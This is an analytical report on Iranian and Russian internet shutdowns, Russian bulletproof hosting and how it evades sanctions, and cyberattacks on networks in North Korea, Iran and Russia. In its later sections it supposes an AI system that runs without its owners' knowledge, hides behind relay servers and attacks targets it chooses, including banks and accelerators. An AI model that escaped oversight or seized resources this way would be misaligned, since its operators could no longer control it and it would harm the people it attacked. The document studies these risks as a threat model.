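Iran began building its National Information Network around 2012 so that the country could function without the global internet. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, recalls mapping it that year from servers inside Iran. Like North Korea's Kwangmyong, it used private addresses, which nobody abroad can contact directly. But ordinary Iranians normally have access to both the national network and the global internet, and many servers in Iran also have public addresses.

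Filtering equipment controls traffic between Iran and the rest of the world. When a user looks up a forbidden website, the system can reply with the address of a page saying the site is blocked. If the user already has the right address, the equipment can read the site's name at the start of an encrypted connection and cut the connection. This is a form of deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic as well as its destination. The inspection works in both directions, so it can also stop someone abroad from reaching a server in Iran.

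Russia has too many internet links across its borders to filter everything in one place. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law instead requires operators to install filtering boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU, inside their own networks. The regulator Roskomnadzor controls the boxes centrally. The opposition group ACF says they now cover most of the country's providers. New rules for centralised management of the network took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No 1667 on approval of the rules for centralised management*.

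The rules revived fears that Moscow would leave the global internet. Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* quotes members of parliament who denied any such plan, although one said a full disconnection was possible if foreigners interfered in the September 2026 elections. The state may also reduce the number of operators. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska, 2026) reports plans for stricter licences that would make entering the home internet market much more expensive. With fewer operators, Russia's system would be easier to control centrally, as Iran's already is.

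### Iran's shutdowns

Iran used to cut connections partly by withdrawing its BGP routes. In June 2025 it kept the routes and filtered the traffic instead.

| Shutdown | Duration | Main method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawing routes and blocking traffic | Near-total loss of foreign access |
| September 2022 | Nightly for about 2 weeks | Cutting mobile networks | Fixed lines stayed online |
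| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtering | International traffic down about 90% |
| January 2026 | About 10 days before it began to ease | Filtering | Traffic near zero |
| February to May 2026 | 88 days | Filtering | Traffic well under 1% of normal |

The government said the June 2025 shutdown, during the war with Israel, was meant to deter cyberattacks. Another shutdown came during mass protests in January 2026. At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, TIC started withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. This had little effect on users because IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic. At 16:30 UTC traffic on the older system, IPv4, started to collapse, and by 18:45 it had almost stopped. About 98% of Iran's IPv4 addresses still had routes, so the country would have looked online to an analyst who checked only BGP data.

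Whether foreign carriers took part is disputed. Whisper Security noticed that Rostelecom's routes to Iran had disappeared and concluded that "even allies cut the connection". Madory's account is more convincing. He found that at 19:00 UTC, after the traffic had stopped, TIC dropped Rostelecom, another transit supplier and all the networks it swaps traffic with for free. He also saw the Rostelecom link return within two weeks, while Whisper Security recorded no recovery.

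Because TIC kept its IPv4 routes, it could let selected users through, a practice called whitelisting. If it had withdrawn the routes, nobody in Iran would have been reachable, as happened in Egypt in 2011. IPM's universities got several hours of access on 9 January. From 13 January, traffic to TIC's own network rose and fell with the time of day, which Madory interpreted as approved users connecting through it.

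Most Iranian machines were reachable again by the last week of January. IPinfo found 480 networks, eight fewer than before the shutdown. But traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level, because filters still blocked most foreign services. Aceto and colleagues cite a list of approved services that included Google, GitHub and ChatGPT.

The second shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1% of previous levels, again without significant changes in the IPv4 routes. The whitelist was ready this time, and *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that the traffic that still got through was soon orders of magnitude greater than in January. Officials and supporters of the government had unfiltered "white SIM cards", and mobile operators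 began selling a "Pro Internet" service to a limited group.

President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered access restored on 26 May. Cloudflare (2026) reported that traffic that day reached 40% of its highest level so far in 2026. VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026) reports that hardliners and the Revolutionary Guard opposed the order and that a court suspended it. The government has since admitted that its agencies sometimes deliberately slow the internet.

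### Russia's tests and mobile shutdowns

Russia has never disconnected the whole country from the global internet, but it has tested disconnecting regions. On 6 and 7 December 2024, Roskomnadzor cut off Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia. Monitoring data cited in The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) show a disruption of almost 24 hours in Dagestan. heise's *Russia disconnects three regions from the global Internet* describes the tests as annual and reports that virtual private networks didn't help users get around the block. Some Russian websites also stopped working, including some Yandex services.

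Mobile shutdowns are far more common. Kohanets's *Russia Cuts the Internet More Than Any Country on Earth in 2025* (2026) cites a count of 37,166 hours of disruption in 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so the count must add together outages in different regions. In March 2026, central Moscow went more than two weeks without mobile internet, and businesses lost up to 1 billion rubles a day, according to UNN's *Due to Putin's summit with foreign leaders in Moscow* (2026). OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) estimates that mobile networks carry 50 to 70% of Russia's data.

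The authorities restricted mobile internet in central Moscow again from 27 to 29 October 2026, during two international summits. Voice calls, Wi-Fi and a whitelist of government sites, banks, marketplaces and Russian social media were supposed to keep working, according to *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026). But people complained of delayed payments, and the Moscow Art Theatre asked its audience to print their tickets. The telecoms analyst Yury Bryukvin told Kommersant that even whitelisted services might fail.

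Fixed-line internet in Russia has been disrupted much less than mobile internet. Rostelecom denied in March that it planned to limit home internet to a whitelist, according to Interfax's *Rostelecom denies media information about restrictions on home internet* (2026). On 23 November, users in Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with both mobile and home connections. The cause was unknown, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

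### Could a data center stay online?

Servers can keep running during this kind of shutdown. A mobile shutdown would barely affect a data center on a fixed line in Moscow, and one in Iran could keep running its models even if no traffic crossed the border. To serve users abroad, the Iranian data center would need to be on the whitelist, and IPinfo's data suggest that some networks were on it from the start. The number of visible Iranian networks fell from 488 to 47 in January, and those that remained included state, academic and some commercial cloud networks.

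An AI service would need very little of the remaining capacity. Suppose that 50 copies of a large model, which might run on 16 H100s, each wrote 21 tokens a second and each token took up four bytes:

50 × 21 × 4 × 8 bits ≈ 34 kilobits a second

Encryption and addressing could increase this tenfold, to about 0.34 megabits. One thousandth of the initial capacity of the land route through Russia and Azerbaijan is 540 megabits, which could carry the output of about 1,600 such clusters. A government could therefore shut down 99.9% of its country's traffic without affecting an AI service it wants to keep online.

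The strongest evidence against this comes from the first days of the January shutdown. Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) found that domestic networks and phone services failed along with foreign access, and Aceto and colleagues add that even the privileged SIM cards stopped working. An AI service in Tehran would have lost most of its Iranian users as well as its foreign ones, though nothing suggests that its servers would have stopped running. Both accounts treat the outage as a deliberate attempt by the authorities to stop protesters from communicating. The domestic network came back while foreign access was still restricted.

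The Russian failures look less deliberate, since a test of a domestic internet should not disable Yandex. Many Russian websites probably load code, fonts or login systems from servers abroad and break when those servers are unreachable. An engineer could avoid this by hosting an open-weight model in Russia, along with its login and payment systems.

The case for hosting is better established in Iran than in Russia. Iran kept selected services connected for almost three months, while the longest reported Russian test of full isolation lasted about a day and covered three small regions. Russia also has more carriers to fall back on than Iran and has needed them less often.

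All this applies only to an operator with the government's support. In Iran, a criminal group, or an AI system running without its owners' knowledge, would have lost its foreign connection along with everyone else. It might have borrowed a whitelisted connection, but Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes a crackdown on Iranians who shared theirs.

### Satellite terminals

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, gives people in Iran a link that doesn't pass through TIC. SpaceX began allowing connections from Iran after the 2022 protests, without an Iranian telecoms licence or permission to use the country's radio spectrum. Activists have smuggled in terminals and built small networks around them.

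At a typical upload speed of 10 megabits a second, a Starlink terminal could carry the output of about 30 of the clusters described above. A terminal would let a hidden operator stay online through a national shutdown, but the operator would depend on SpaceX. SpaceX knows roughly where each active terminal is and can disable it, and the US government could press the company to do so. Outsiders could therefore disconnect an AI service on Starlink more easily than one on a whitelisted fiber line.

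Iran asked the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union to stop Starlink's service in the country. In November 2025 the board urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the operator disable unauthorised terminals in Iran. The board can't enforce its decisions, and Starlink kept working there.

Iran has also targeted the terminals directly. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the state body overseeing the internet, claimed that Iran disabled terminals for the first time in January 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*. He didn't say how, or how many. Madory describes a new form of jamming in some cities. An anonymous telecoms expert in Tehran, cited in UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026), said the authorities can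 also fake GPS signals, which makes new terminals hard to activate, and that they find equipment through patrols, drone searches and raids on sellers. The article reports prison terms of up to two years for having a terminal and up to five for importing or distributing one. Prosecutors who add an espionage charge can seek the death penalty.

SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink service in Russia. Russians have had less reason to smuggle terminals in, because their home internet has mostly kept working.

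## Why does criminal hosting survive in Russia?

Criminal hosting survives in Russia mainly because the authorities seldom act against hosting companies whose customers attack only foreigners. These companies can also move their internet addresses to a new legal owner within days of a sanction. Known as bulletproof hosts, they rent out servers and ignore abuse complaints and takedown requests. Their customers include ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Bulletproof hosting is the best-documented case of harmful computing that keeps running in a sanctioned state, though the servers are ordinary ones and there is no public sign that the hosts offer AI accelerators.

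### How the business works

Hosts find their customers on criminal forums. Andrey Sochnikov, who edits an investigative team at RFE/RL, describes small Russian providers that rent servers to criminal groups very cheaply, often for cryptocurrency. The customer can abandon a server after one or two operations. His account appears in *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender 2025), an investigation of the Russian host Aeza Group.

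A host needs internet addresses, which it can lease in blocks from their owners. It also needs a data center to hold its servers and a carrier to announce its addresses to other networks. These suppliers are often ordinary companies with many lawful customers. A supplier that receives too many complaints may refuse a known host, but the host can apply again under another name. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian administrator of First VPN, a service that hid the origin of ransomware attacks, rented servers under the names "Maksim Sorin" and "Roman Chabanenko".

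Resellers add another step between a complaint and the criminal. A security researcher who complains about an address usually reaches the company registered as its holder, which may pass the message to a reseller, who may pass it to the criminal. Arseny Penzev, a co-founder of Aeza, told Vejnbender's outlet that his company forwards complaints to the client and "that is where our mission ends". He also said that BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market, had been the client of a reseller, and that Aeza ended the contract after many reports from Spamhaus, a service that tracks spam and cybercrime. If this is true, complaints can work when enough of them come from an organisation whose blacklists other networks use.

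Shell companies protect the host from sanctions. Suppose the United States sanctions company A, which holds a block of 256 IP addresses. Company A transfers the block to company B, newly registered in another country. Company B announces the same addresses through the same carrier, and the servers stay where they are. The carrier can say it has no contract with a sanctioned company, and customers may notice nothing.

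### The three hosts sanctioned in 2025

On 11 February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a hosting company based in the Siberian city of Barnaul, and two of its administrators for renting servers to users of LockBit, a type of ransomware. LockBit attacks had taken more than $120 million from thousands of victims, according to Associated Press (2025). Britain also sanctioned XHOST, a British front company that it said Zservers' operators had used to support and obscure the business (Government of Jersey, 2025). Zservers had servers in the United States, Russia, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland, ForkLog reports. Within days of the sanctions, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline.

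The United States sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russian IT company Aeza Group over ransomware operations* lists the customers the Treasury named, including the BianLian ransomware group and the sellers of Meduza, a program that steals passwords. The security company Silent Push then saw Aeza's addresses move to a different autonomous system.

*Radní za AfD pomáhal obcházet protiruské sankce* (Šturmová, 2026) reports that some of the addresses went to Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian company that belongs to a local politician from the German party AfD. Some ranges later passed to another company, Hypercore. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November 2025 as a front for Aeza, according to The Record.

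In *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, the Swedish non-profit Qurium traced what was left of the network a year later. At the end of 2022, Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses. By September 2026, Aeza International and a linked provider, NetCrafters, were using more than 137,000, and eleven legal entities held over two thirds of them. The Russian security site SecurityLab points out that some of the growth may have come before the sanctions, and that nobody has shown that all of these addresses serve criminals. The study is still strong evidence that the sanctions didn't disconnect Aeza, because public routing records show the same technical links under the new names.

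Media Land, in St Petersburg, is the oldest of the three. Its owner, Alexander Volosovik, and a colleague had served criminals for ten years when the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned them in November 2025, according to the Australian Federal Police (2025). On 14 July 2026 a US court unsealed an indictment of Volosovik, two associates and two companies. The US Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* says criminal groups used the companies' services against 42 victims in 21 states, causing more than $62 million in losses. Media Land had equipment in Russia, China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. One of its sanctioned subsidiaries is called Data Center Kirishi, after a town near St Petersburg, which suggests the group also has its own building.

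No court has tested these allegations. Eight months after the sanctions, FBI official Brett Leatherman said that Media Land's operators were "likely still shielding criminal activity" (Lyngaas, 2026, *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*). He gave no details, but the sanctions were unlikely to close a company whose staff, bank accounts and perhaps main building are in Russia.

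The European Union has been slower to act. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, it sanctioned four organisations in July 2026, including Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud but not Aeza.

### Seizures outside Russia

Police have done more damage to criminal hosts than sanctions have, but only where they could reach the servers. The clearest example is Stark Industries, a hosting company that two Moldovan brothers founded two weeks before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Pro-Russian hackers used it heavily. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how the brothers escaped EU sanctions in May 2025. The press had reported their names about 12 days beforehand, and they used the time to move the network to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans, which another Dutch company, MIRhosting, connected to the internet. The security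 firm GreyNoise saw the same scanning and attack traffic move from the old network to the new one between August and November.

On 18 May 2026 Dutch financial investigators raided three business addresses and two data centers, seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men on suspicion of violating the sanctions. They could do this because the servers were in the Netherlands, in Dronten and near Schiphol airport, whereas seizing servers in Barnaul or St Petersburg would have required the cooperation of the Russian police.

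European and North American police also dismantled First VPN in May 2026, after 12 years of operation. CNews reports that in October Virtualine, another bulletproof host, lost most of its servers and the FBI seized its main domain. It is too early to tell whether Virtualine will return under another name.

Lyngaas writes that the FBI now concentrates on criminals' computing tools, some of them outside Russia, because Russia continues to harbour the criminals themselves. Hosts could respond by moving more servers into Russia, but their service would be somewhat slower, and many foreign network operators are suspicious of traffic from Russian addresses. These drawbacks are probably why so many of the hosts' machines have been in the Netherlands and Finland.

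### Why Russia tolerates the hosts

Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, which is a common explanation for why criminal hosting survives there. The policy protects Volosovik from an American court as long as he stays in Russia. Police in other countries have arrested prominent Russian suspects who travelled abroad, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. But Russia could still try these people itself, and the ban on extradition doesn't explain why it rarely does.

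A better explanation for the survival of criminal hosting is that the victims are foreign. Ransomware groups have long forbidden attacks on Russia and other former Soviet states. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) found that since May 2024 operators have also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Russian prosecutors can therefore ignore these groups without facing complaints from Russian hospitals or banks.

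Recorded Future thinks ties to the state matter at least as much. Its first study, *Dark Covenant*, describes spoken and unspoken agreements between criminals and officials, from direct cooperation to silent tolerance. The second, *Dark Covenant 2.0*, follows the relationship into the war with Ukraine. The third describes a "managed market" in which the state protects criminals who are useful to it and sacrifices others.

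The evidence comes largely from leaked chats between members of Conti and Trickbot, two closely linked ransomware groups. In these chats, a member called "Professor" gave a list to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and knew that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information on COVID-19. A developer of other malware claimed that Trickbot's leader, Vitaly Kovalev, had links to the FSB, the domestic security service. Germany lists Kovalev as wanted, but by October 2025 Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him.

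Recorded Future says in its summary that the chats expose "direct, tasking-level coordination", but in the body of the study it calls the evidence of tasking "anecdotal". The second description is fairer, because criminals have reasons to exaggerate their connections and Recorded Future can't tell whether "Professor" was an informant or was paying bribes to avoid arrest, though it considers bribery likely in general. An official who takes money to leave a host alone may be acting for himself rather than for the Kremlin.

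The evidence is firmer that the state and its supporters use the same hosts as the criminals. Aeza's servers supported Doppelganger, a campaign that spread pro-Kremlin articles on copies of Western news sites, and a Russia-aligned hacking group also rented from Aeza, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek's *US Charges Russian Individuals and Firms for Running Cybercrime Services* reports that, according to US prosecutors, Media Land's clients included state-sponsored groups. Renting servers to such clients gives the state a reason to keep a host running, but doesn't prove that anyone in government has promised to protect the host.

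Sochnikov gives a less sinister reason for some of the tolerance. He says the authorities have tried for years to control all internet traffic in Russia but still don't fully understand how it works, which leaves room for small hosts. This could explain why obscure providers survive, but it doesn't easily explain the survival of Media Land, which was a registered company with an office in St Petersburg and had been notorious for a decade.

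### When Russia has made arrests

Russia does sometimes arrest cybercriminals, and these cases help to test the explanations.

| Target | Russian action | Main victims | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvil, a ransomware group | Arrests in January 2022 | Foreign | US requests |
| Cryptex and UAPS, money laundering services | Nearly 100 arrests, announced in October 2024 | Foreign | US and European seizures a week earlier |
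| Aeza's founders | Arrests, announced in April 2025 | Russian | Investigation of a drug market |

The REvil arrests came during a brief period of cooperation between Moscow and Washington, after a ransomware attack shut down a large American fuel pipeline in 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests, and the cooperation ended. In October 2024 a military court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court sentenced four more to five years but released them because they had already spent that long in custody. All eight received prison terms, although Recorded Future, which dates the arrests to 2023, cites reports of suspended sentences. The punishments were lighter than an American court would probably have imposed.

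In the Cryptex case, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of rubles worth $16 million about a week after Western governments acted against the services. Recorded Future concludes that the Russian authorities had known about the services for some time and acted only when foreign pressure made it worthwhile. The claim about prior knowledge is convincing, because nobody could prepare an operation that large in a week. The motive is less certain, since the Western announcement may have forced investigators to act before the suspects fled.

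Aeza's founders were charged with drug trafficking and taking part in a criminal organisation, not with helping hackers. Aeza had hosted BlackSprut, a market that sold drugs to Russians and handled $1.85 billion in transactions between January and September 2025. The founders were arrested over BlackSprut even though Aeza had also hosted a pro-Kremlin campaign. The company's hosting service was still running in December 2025, eight months after the arrests.

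Recorded Future's theory can explain all three cases if the people arrested were worth less to the state than the trouble they caused. But outsiders seldom know what a group is worth to the state, and tend to infer it from whether Russia has arrested anyone. A simpler explanation that fits the evidence about as well is that Russian officials ignore crimes against foreigners unless the crimes also hurt Russians or foreign pressure becomes strong enough, and that some criminals have friends who can protect them even then. Under either explanation, a host is safe only under certain conditions, and may not know when those conditions have changed.

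### Would the same hosts shelter an AI system?

Western governments describe the three hosts as renting out servers, addresses and domains. The US Justice Department's account of Media Land refers to "computer servers and related internet services" and doesn't mention accelerators. A host might still offer a GPU server to a customer who asked for one, but a business that relies on cheap machines customers can abandon has little reason to keep GPU servers in stock. One machine with eight H100s costs $260,000 at the average price of the servers that went from India to Russia in 2024.

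An ordinary server can run a large language model, but slowly. Mistral Large 4, the trillion-parameter model described earlier, uses about 52 billion parameters for each token, or 26 gigabytes at four bits each. A large modern server without any accelerator can hold the whole model in 768 gigabytes of memory and read about 460 gigabytes a second:

460 ÷ 26 ≈ 18 tokens a second

That is the upper limit for a single conversation, whereas 16 H100s could run perhaps 50 faster ones. That limit would be enough for one patient hacker, but not for a large automated operation.

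Bulletproof hosts would be more useful for hiding an AI system than for running it. Its operator could keep the accelerators in a private Russian data center and rent an ordinary server from a bulletproof host to relay the traffic. The cheapest server could carry the output of those 50 conversations. If police seized the relay, the operator could rent another the same day. The accelerators would be harder to replace, but foreign police could not seize them in Russia.

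The operator would still have to get accelerators, and the criminal market is less help with that. Russia's stock is small and belongs largely to banks, technology companies and cloud providers that are short of chips themselves. These owners have more to lose than a small host in Barnaul. A customer could rent from one of them under a false name, as First VPN's administrator did with ordinary servers, but a provider that discovered the deception could easily replace the customer.

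Russia's response would probably depend on who controls the AI system. If a gang used a model only to break into foreign companies, the authorities would have the same reasons to ignore the gang or ask it for favours as they have with ransomware groups. Those groups can keep their promise not to attack Russians because people choose the targets. Nobody could make that promise for an AI system that was outside its operators' control and chose its own targets. It might break into Russian banks or take over Russian accelerators because they were the nearest available.

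The Russian state would then have a direct interest in stopping it, as it had with BlackSprut. But the state would first have to recognise the danger, and officials who had taken money to leave the operator alone would have a reason not to look. Even if the government wanted to act, arrests might not be enough. Aeza's servers kept running after its founders were arrested, and an AI system might need its operators even less than a hosting company does.

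## What have cyber operations done to networks in these states?

Foreign hackers can sometimes disable servers in St Petersburg or Tehran that foreign police can't seize. Hackers have taken North Korea's websites offline, corrupted data at Iranian banks and disabled the computers of Russia's largest airline. Most services returned within hours or days, though some repairs took months. No public case shows that a cyber operation permanently removed a computing capability from any of the three states.

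### North Korea's outages

The best-measured case is North Korea's outage of December 2014. The United States had blamed North Korea for a destructive attack on the film studio Sony Pictures and vowed to respond. On 22 December all four of North Korea's networks went offline, as Biddle (2014) reported in *N.Korea's Internet collapses after Sony hack*. The network company Dyn measured an outage of 9 hours and 31 minutes that day and another of more than five hours on 27 December, according to CircleID's *Watching North Korea's Internet Connectivity Go Up and Down Via Twitter* (2014). The connection kept failing between those two outages, and Satter (2014), in *NKorea outage a case study in online uncertainties*, cites a count of seven outages in 48 hours. Besides Dyn's measurements, CAIDA's *North Korean Internet outages observed* tracked the same four address blocks with routing data from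 two public projects.

Nobody has established who or what caused the outages. The hacker group Lizard Squad tweeted about the longest one only about four hours after it began, when anyone could see that the country was offline. Other accounts had used the slogan "Operation RIP North Korea" since 18 December, the day the security company Arbor first saw attacks. North Korea Tech's *North Korea's Internet back after probable attack* concludes that it is impossible to tell whether either group was responsible.

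North Korea blamed the United States for the outage. Doug Madory, then at Dyn, doubted that a state was responsible, because a state should not have needed hours to take down such a tiny network (Xconomy's *A Bad Week for North Korea's Rickety Internet, But Who's to Blame?*). His argument assumes that the attacker was in a hurry. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, leaned towards a flood of hostile traffic as the cause and noted that a British teenager had recently admitted to a huge attack of that kind (CIO's *Garden-variety DDoS attack knocks North Korea off the Internet*).

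An ordinary failure could also explain some of the disruption. On 27 December the mobile 3G network stopped along with the internet, according to Chinese state media cited in *N. Korea suffers another Internet shutdown* (2014). A power failure could stop domestic phone calls, which a flood of traffic on the Chinese link normally would not. However, the Chinese reporters may have meant only that mobile access to the internet stopped.

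There is less evidence about the American operation of 2017. The Diplomat's *How to Make Sense of Offensive US Cyber Operations* (2017) summarises a Washington Post report that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had targeted the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. Unnamed officials called the effects temporary and not destructive, but said some North Korean hackers complained that they couldn't get online to work. SecurityWeek dates the operation to 22–30 September. The Council on Foreign Relations' public tracker entry, *Targeting North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau* (2017), relies on the same officials, so it is not independent evidence.

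North Korea's Russian link opened the day after the operation ended. The two countries must have started planning it earlier, but once it was open, a later attacker would have to flood two links instead of one.

In January 2022, practically all of North Korea's few dozen websites went offline on several different days, according to a Wired article quoted in *North Korea Hacked Him. So He Took Down Its Internet* (Dissent, 2022). One of the outages lasted about six hours, according to Gizmodo. An American who called himself P4x told Wired that he had caused the outages alone. North Korean hackers had tried to break into his computer a year earlier, and P4x felt the FBI had ignored his report, according to Phaup (2022).

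P4x's claim is fairly credible, because outside observers had noticed the outages before he came forward and he showed Wired screen recordings of his attacks. He compared the work to a small or medium-sized security test. The attacks took down North Korea's public-facing websites, but there is no sign that they affected the domestic network. Data Center Dynamics' *North Korean Internet outages caused by US hacker with a grudge* reports that North Koreans with internet access could still open foreign websites.

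### Stuxnet and an isolated network

A network without an internet connection is harder to attack, but it can still be attacked. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* attributes the worm, which came to light in 2010, to the United States and Israel, and notes that many people regard it as the first cyber operation to cause physical destruction.

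Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, which outsiders seldom have for a secret computing site.

### Bank Sepah and Nobitex

On 17 June 2025, during Iran's 12-day war with Israel, hackers attacked Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays military personnel. Predatory Sparrow, a group that many believe has links to Israel (The Record, *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation*), claimed responsibility. The Fars news agency confirmed the attack, but the group's claim to have "destroyed all data", reported in JNS's *Hackers hit Iran's Bank Sepah, disrupt services nationwide*, was an exaggeration.

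The most detailed account comes from Hamidreza Amouzegar, a manager at Dotin, which supplies Sepah's software. He wrote that the main data center had gone offline with all its data apparently corrupted, and that engineers found matching damage at the backup site. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) reports that a second bank, Pasargad, also lost data. Pasargad restored limited services within two days using a portable data center in a suitcase, which Dotin had developed for emergencies. Sepah did not have one, and its customers could not make basic card payments until 20 June, after engineers had rebuilt the system from partial offline backups.

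Amouzegar says Sepah fully recovered on 27 June and that the suitcase system processed more than 60 million transactions before then. The bank normally handled over a billion a month, or about 230 million a week. If most of the 60 million came in the week after card payments resumed, the bank was handling about a quarter of its usual volume.

The recovery date is doubtful. On 29 June Iran International reported that the banks' online services and cash machines were still largely down and that attempts to restore Sepah's backups were failing. Amouzegar's company makes the suitcase, so he had a reason to say the rescue was quick. But he also said that recovery would take months, and he may have counted the bank as recovered once its core systems were running.

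The same group took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which confirmed the attack. Nobitex survived, and the United States sanctioned it a year later, in June 2026. The Treasury said Nobitex had handled more than half of the digital assets flowing into Iran in 2025, according to Willkie's *OFAC designates Iran's largest digital asset exchanges* (2026). That figure includes the months before the attack, but the United States would probably not have sanctioned the exchange if the attack had ruined it.

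### Operations during the 2026 war

The evidence for cyber operations in the 2026 war comes mostly from the attackers. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" (The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). He didn't name any network or say how long the disruption lasted.

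*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Israel was watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras before the war. The newspaper's sources also said a cyber operation had disrupted mobile phones near the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so that his guards could not receive warnings of the strike that killed him. Uren argues that such operations mattered greatly for only about four hours, until Iran shut down its own internet. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Louise Marie Hurel notes that Caine said cyber operations continued throughout the first 57 hours. Both accounts could be right if the later operations achieved less. The shutdown makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell which failures hackers caused.

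In April, Iran's Fars news agency reported that a "significant" amount of American-made communications equipment had stopped working during a US attack in Isfahan province, though it didn't specify which attack, according to Arab Times' *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (2026). Thubron's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* calls the allegation unverified and says the failures reportedly happened while Iran was largely cut off from the global internet. If true, this would be another case of hackers reaching an isolated network. But bombing also cuts power, which makes routers restart, and Iran's whitelisted connections were still open, so the network wasn't completely isolated.

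Attacks continued after the ceasefire, which began on 8 April (Dincel, *Iran says it downed US drone, forced other aircraft to retreat*, 2026). On 13 June a cyberattack disrupted four Iranian banks. Officials told state media that card services at two of them were working again the next day (Xinhua, *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services*, 2026). The banks' coordination council said the attack affected communications equipment that the four shared and deleted no information (Dincel, *Cyberattack disrupts 4 banks, says Iran*, 2026).

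Iran Daily's *Cyberattack-hit services at four Iranian banks being restored* reports that the defenders' protective measures caused part of the banks' outage. The Paypers' *Cyberattack hits Bank Melli, Tejarat, Saderat in Iran* reports that Iran didn't publicly blame anyone. All the details come from Iranian officials, who had good reason to calm the banks' customers.

### Attacks on Russian organisations

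In November 2018, US Cyber Command cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. One person familiar with the operation told the Washington Post, "They basically took the IRA offline" (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Buchanan (2019) dates the operation to the day of the US midterm elections, and according to Coda Story, it lasted several days.

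Both sides agree that the attack happened but disagree about how much damage it did. BBC Russian's sources inside the company said the attack had wiped the servers of the department that targeted the United States. Global Voices reports that RIA FAN, a news outlet with links to the company, confirmed the attack but called it a "complete failure". Coda Story credits the operation with an election that "went off without a hitch", but nobody knows what the company would have done without the attack.

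Since 2024, Ukrainian agencies and hacker groups have claimed to have destroyed many Russian servers. Ukraine's military intelligence said in January 2024 that volunteers had wiped 280 servers at Planeta, a state centre that processes satellite data, but outsiders could not check the number. There is better evidence for an attack on Nodex, an internet provider in St Petersburg, because the company itself told customers in January 2025 that its network had been "destroyed" and that it was restoring from backups.

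The best-documented cyberattack is the one on Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline. On 28 July 2025 the airline's information systems went down, and it cancelled more than 100 flights. Russian prosecutors confirmed a cyberattack, according to AP News' *Cyberattack on Russian airline Aeroflot* (2025). The Ukrainian group Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans claimed responsibility. Silent Crow had also claimed attacks on Russia's property registry and on Rostelecom in January 2025, according to Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot's aftermath* (2025).

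The hackers said they had destroyed about 7,000 physical and virtual servers. *Three major attacks in six months* (Pylypiv, 2025) repeats this figure as fact. A virtual server is a program that behaves like a separate computer, so deleting one destroys no hardware, and one physical machine can run dozens of them. The hackers also said they had broken into Sabre, an airline booking system, but its maker said that Aeroflot doesn't use it (UNITED24 Media, *Russian airline hit by IT outage, pro-Ukraine hackers take credit*, 2025).

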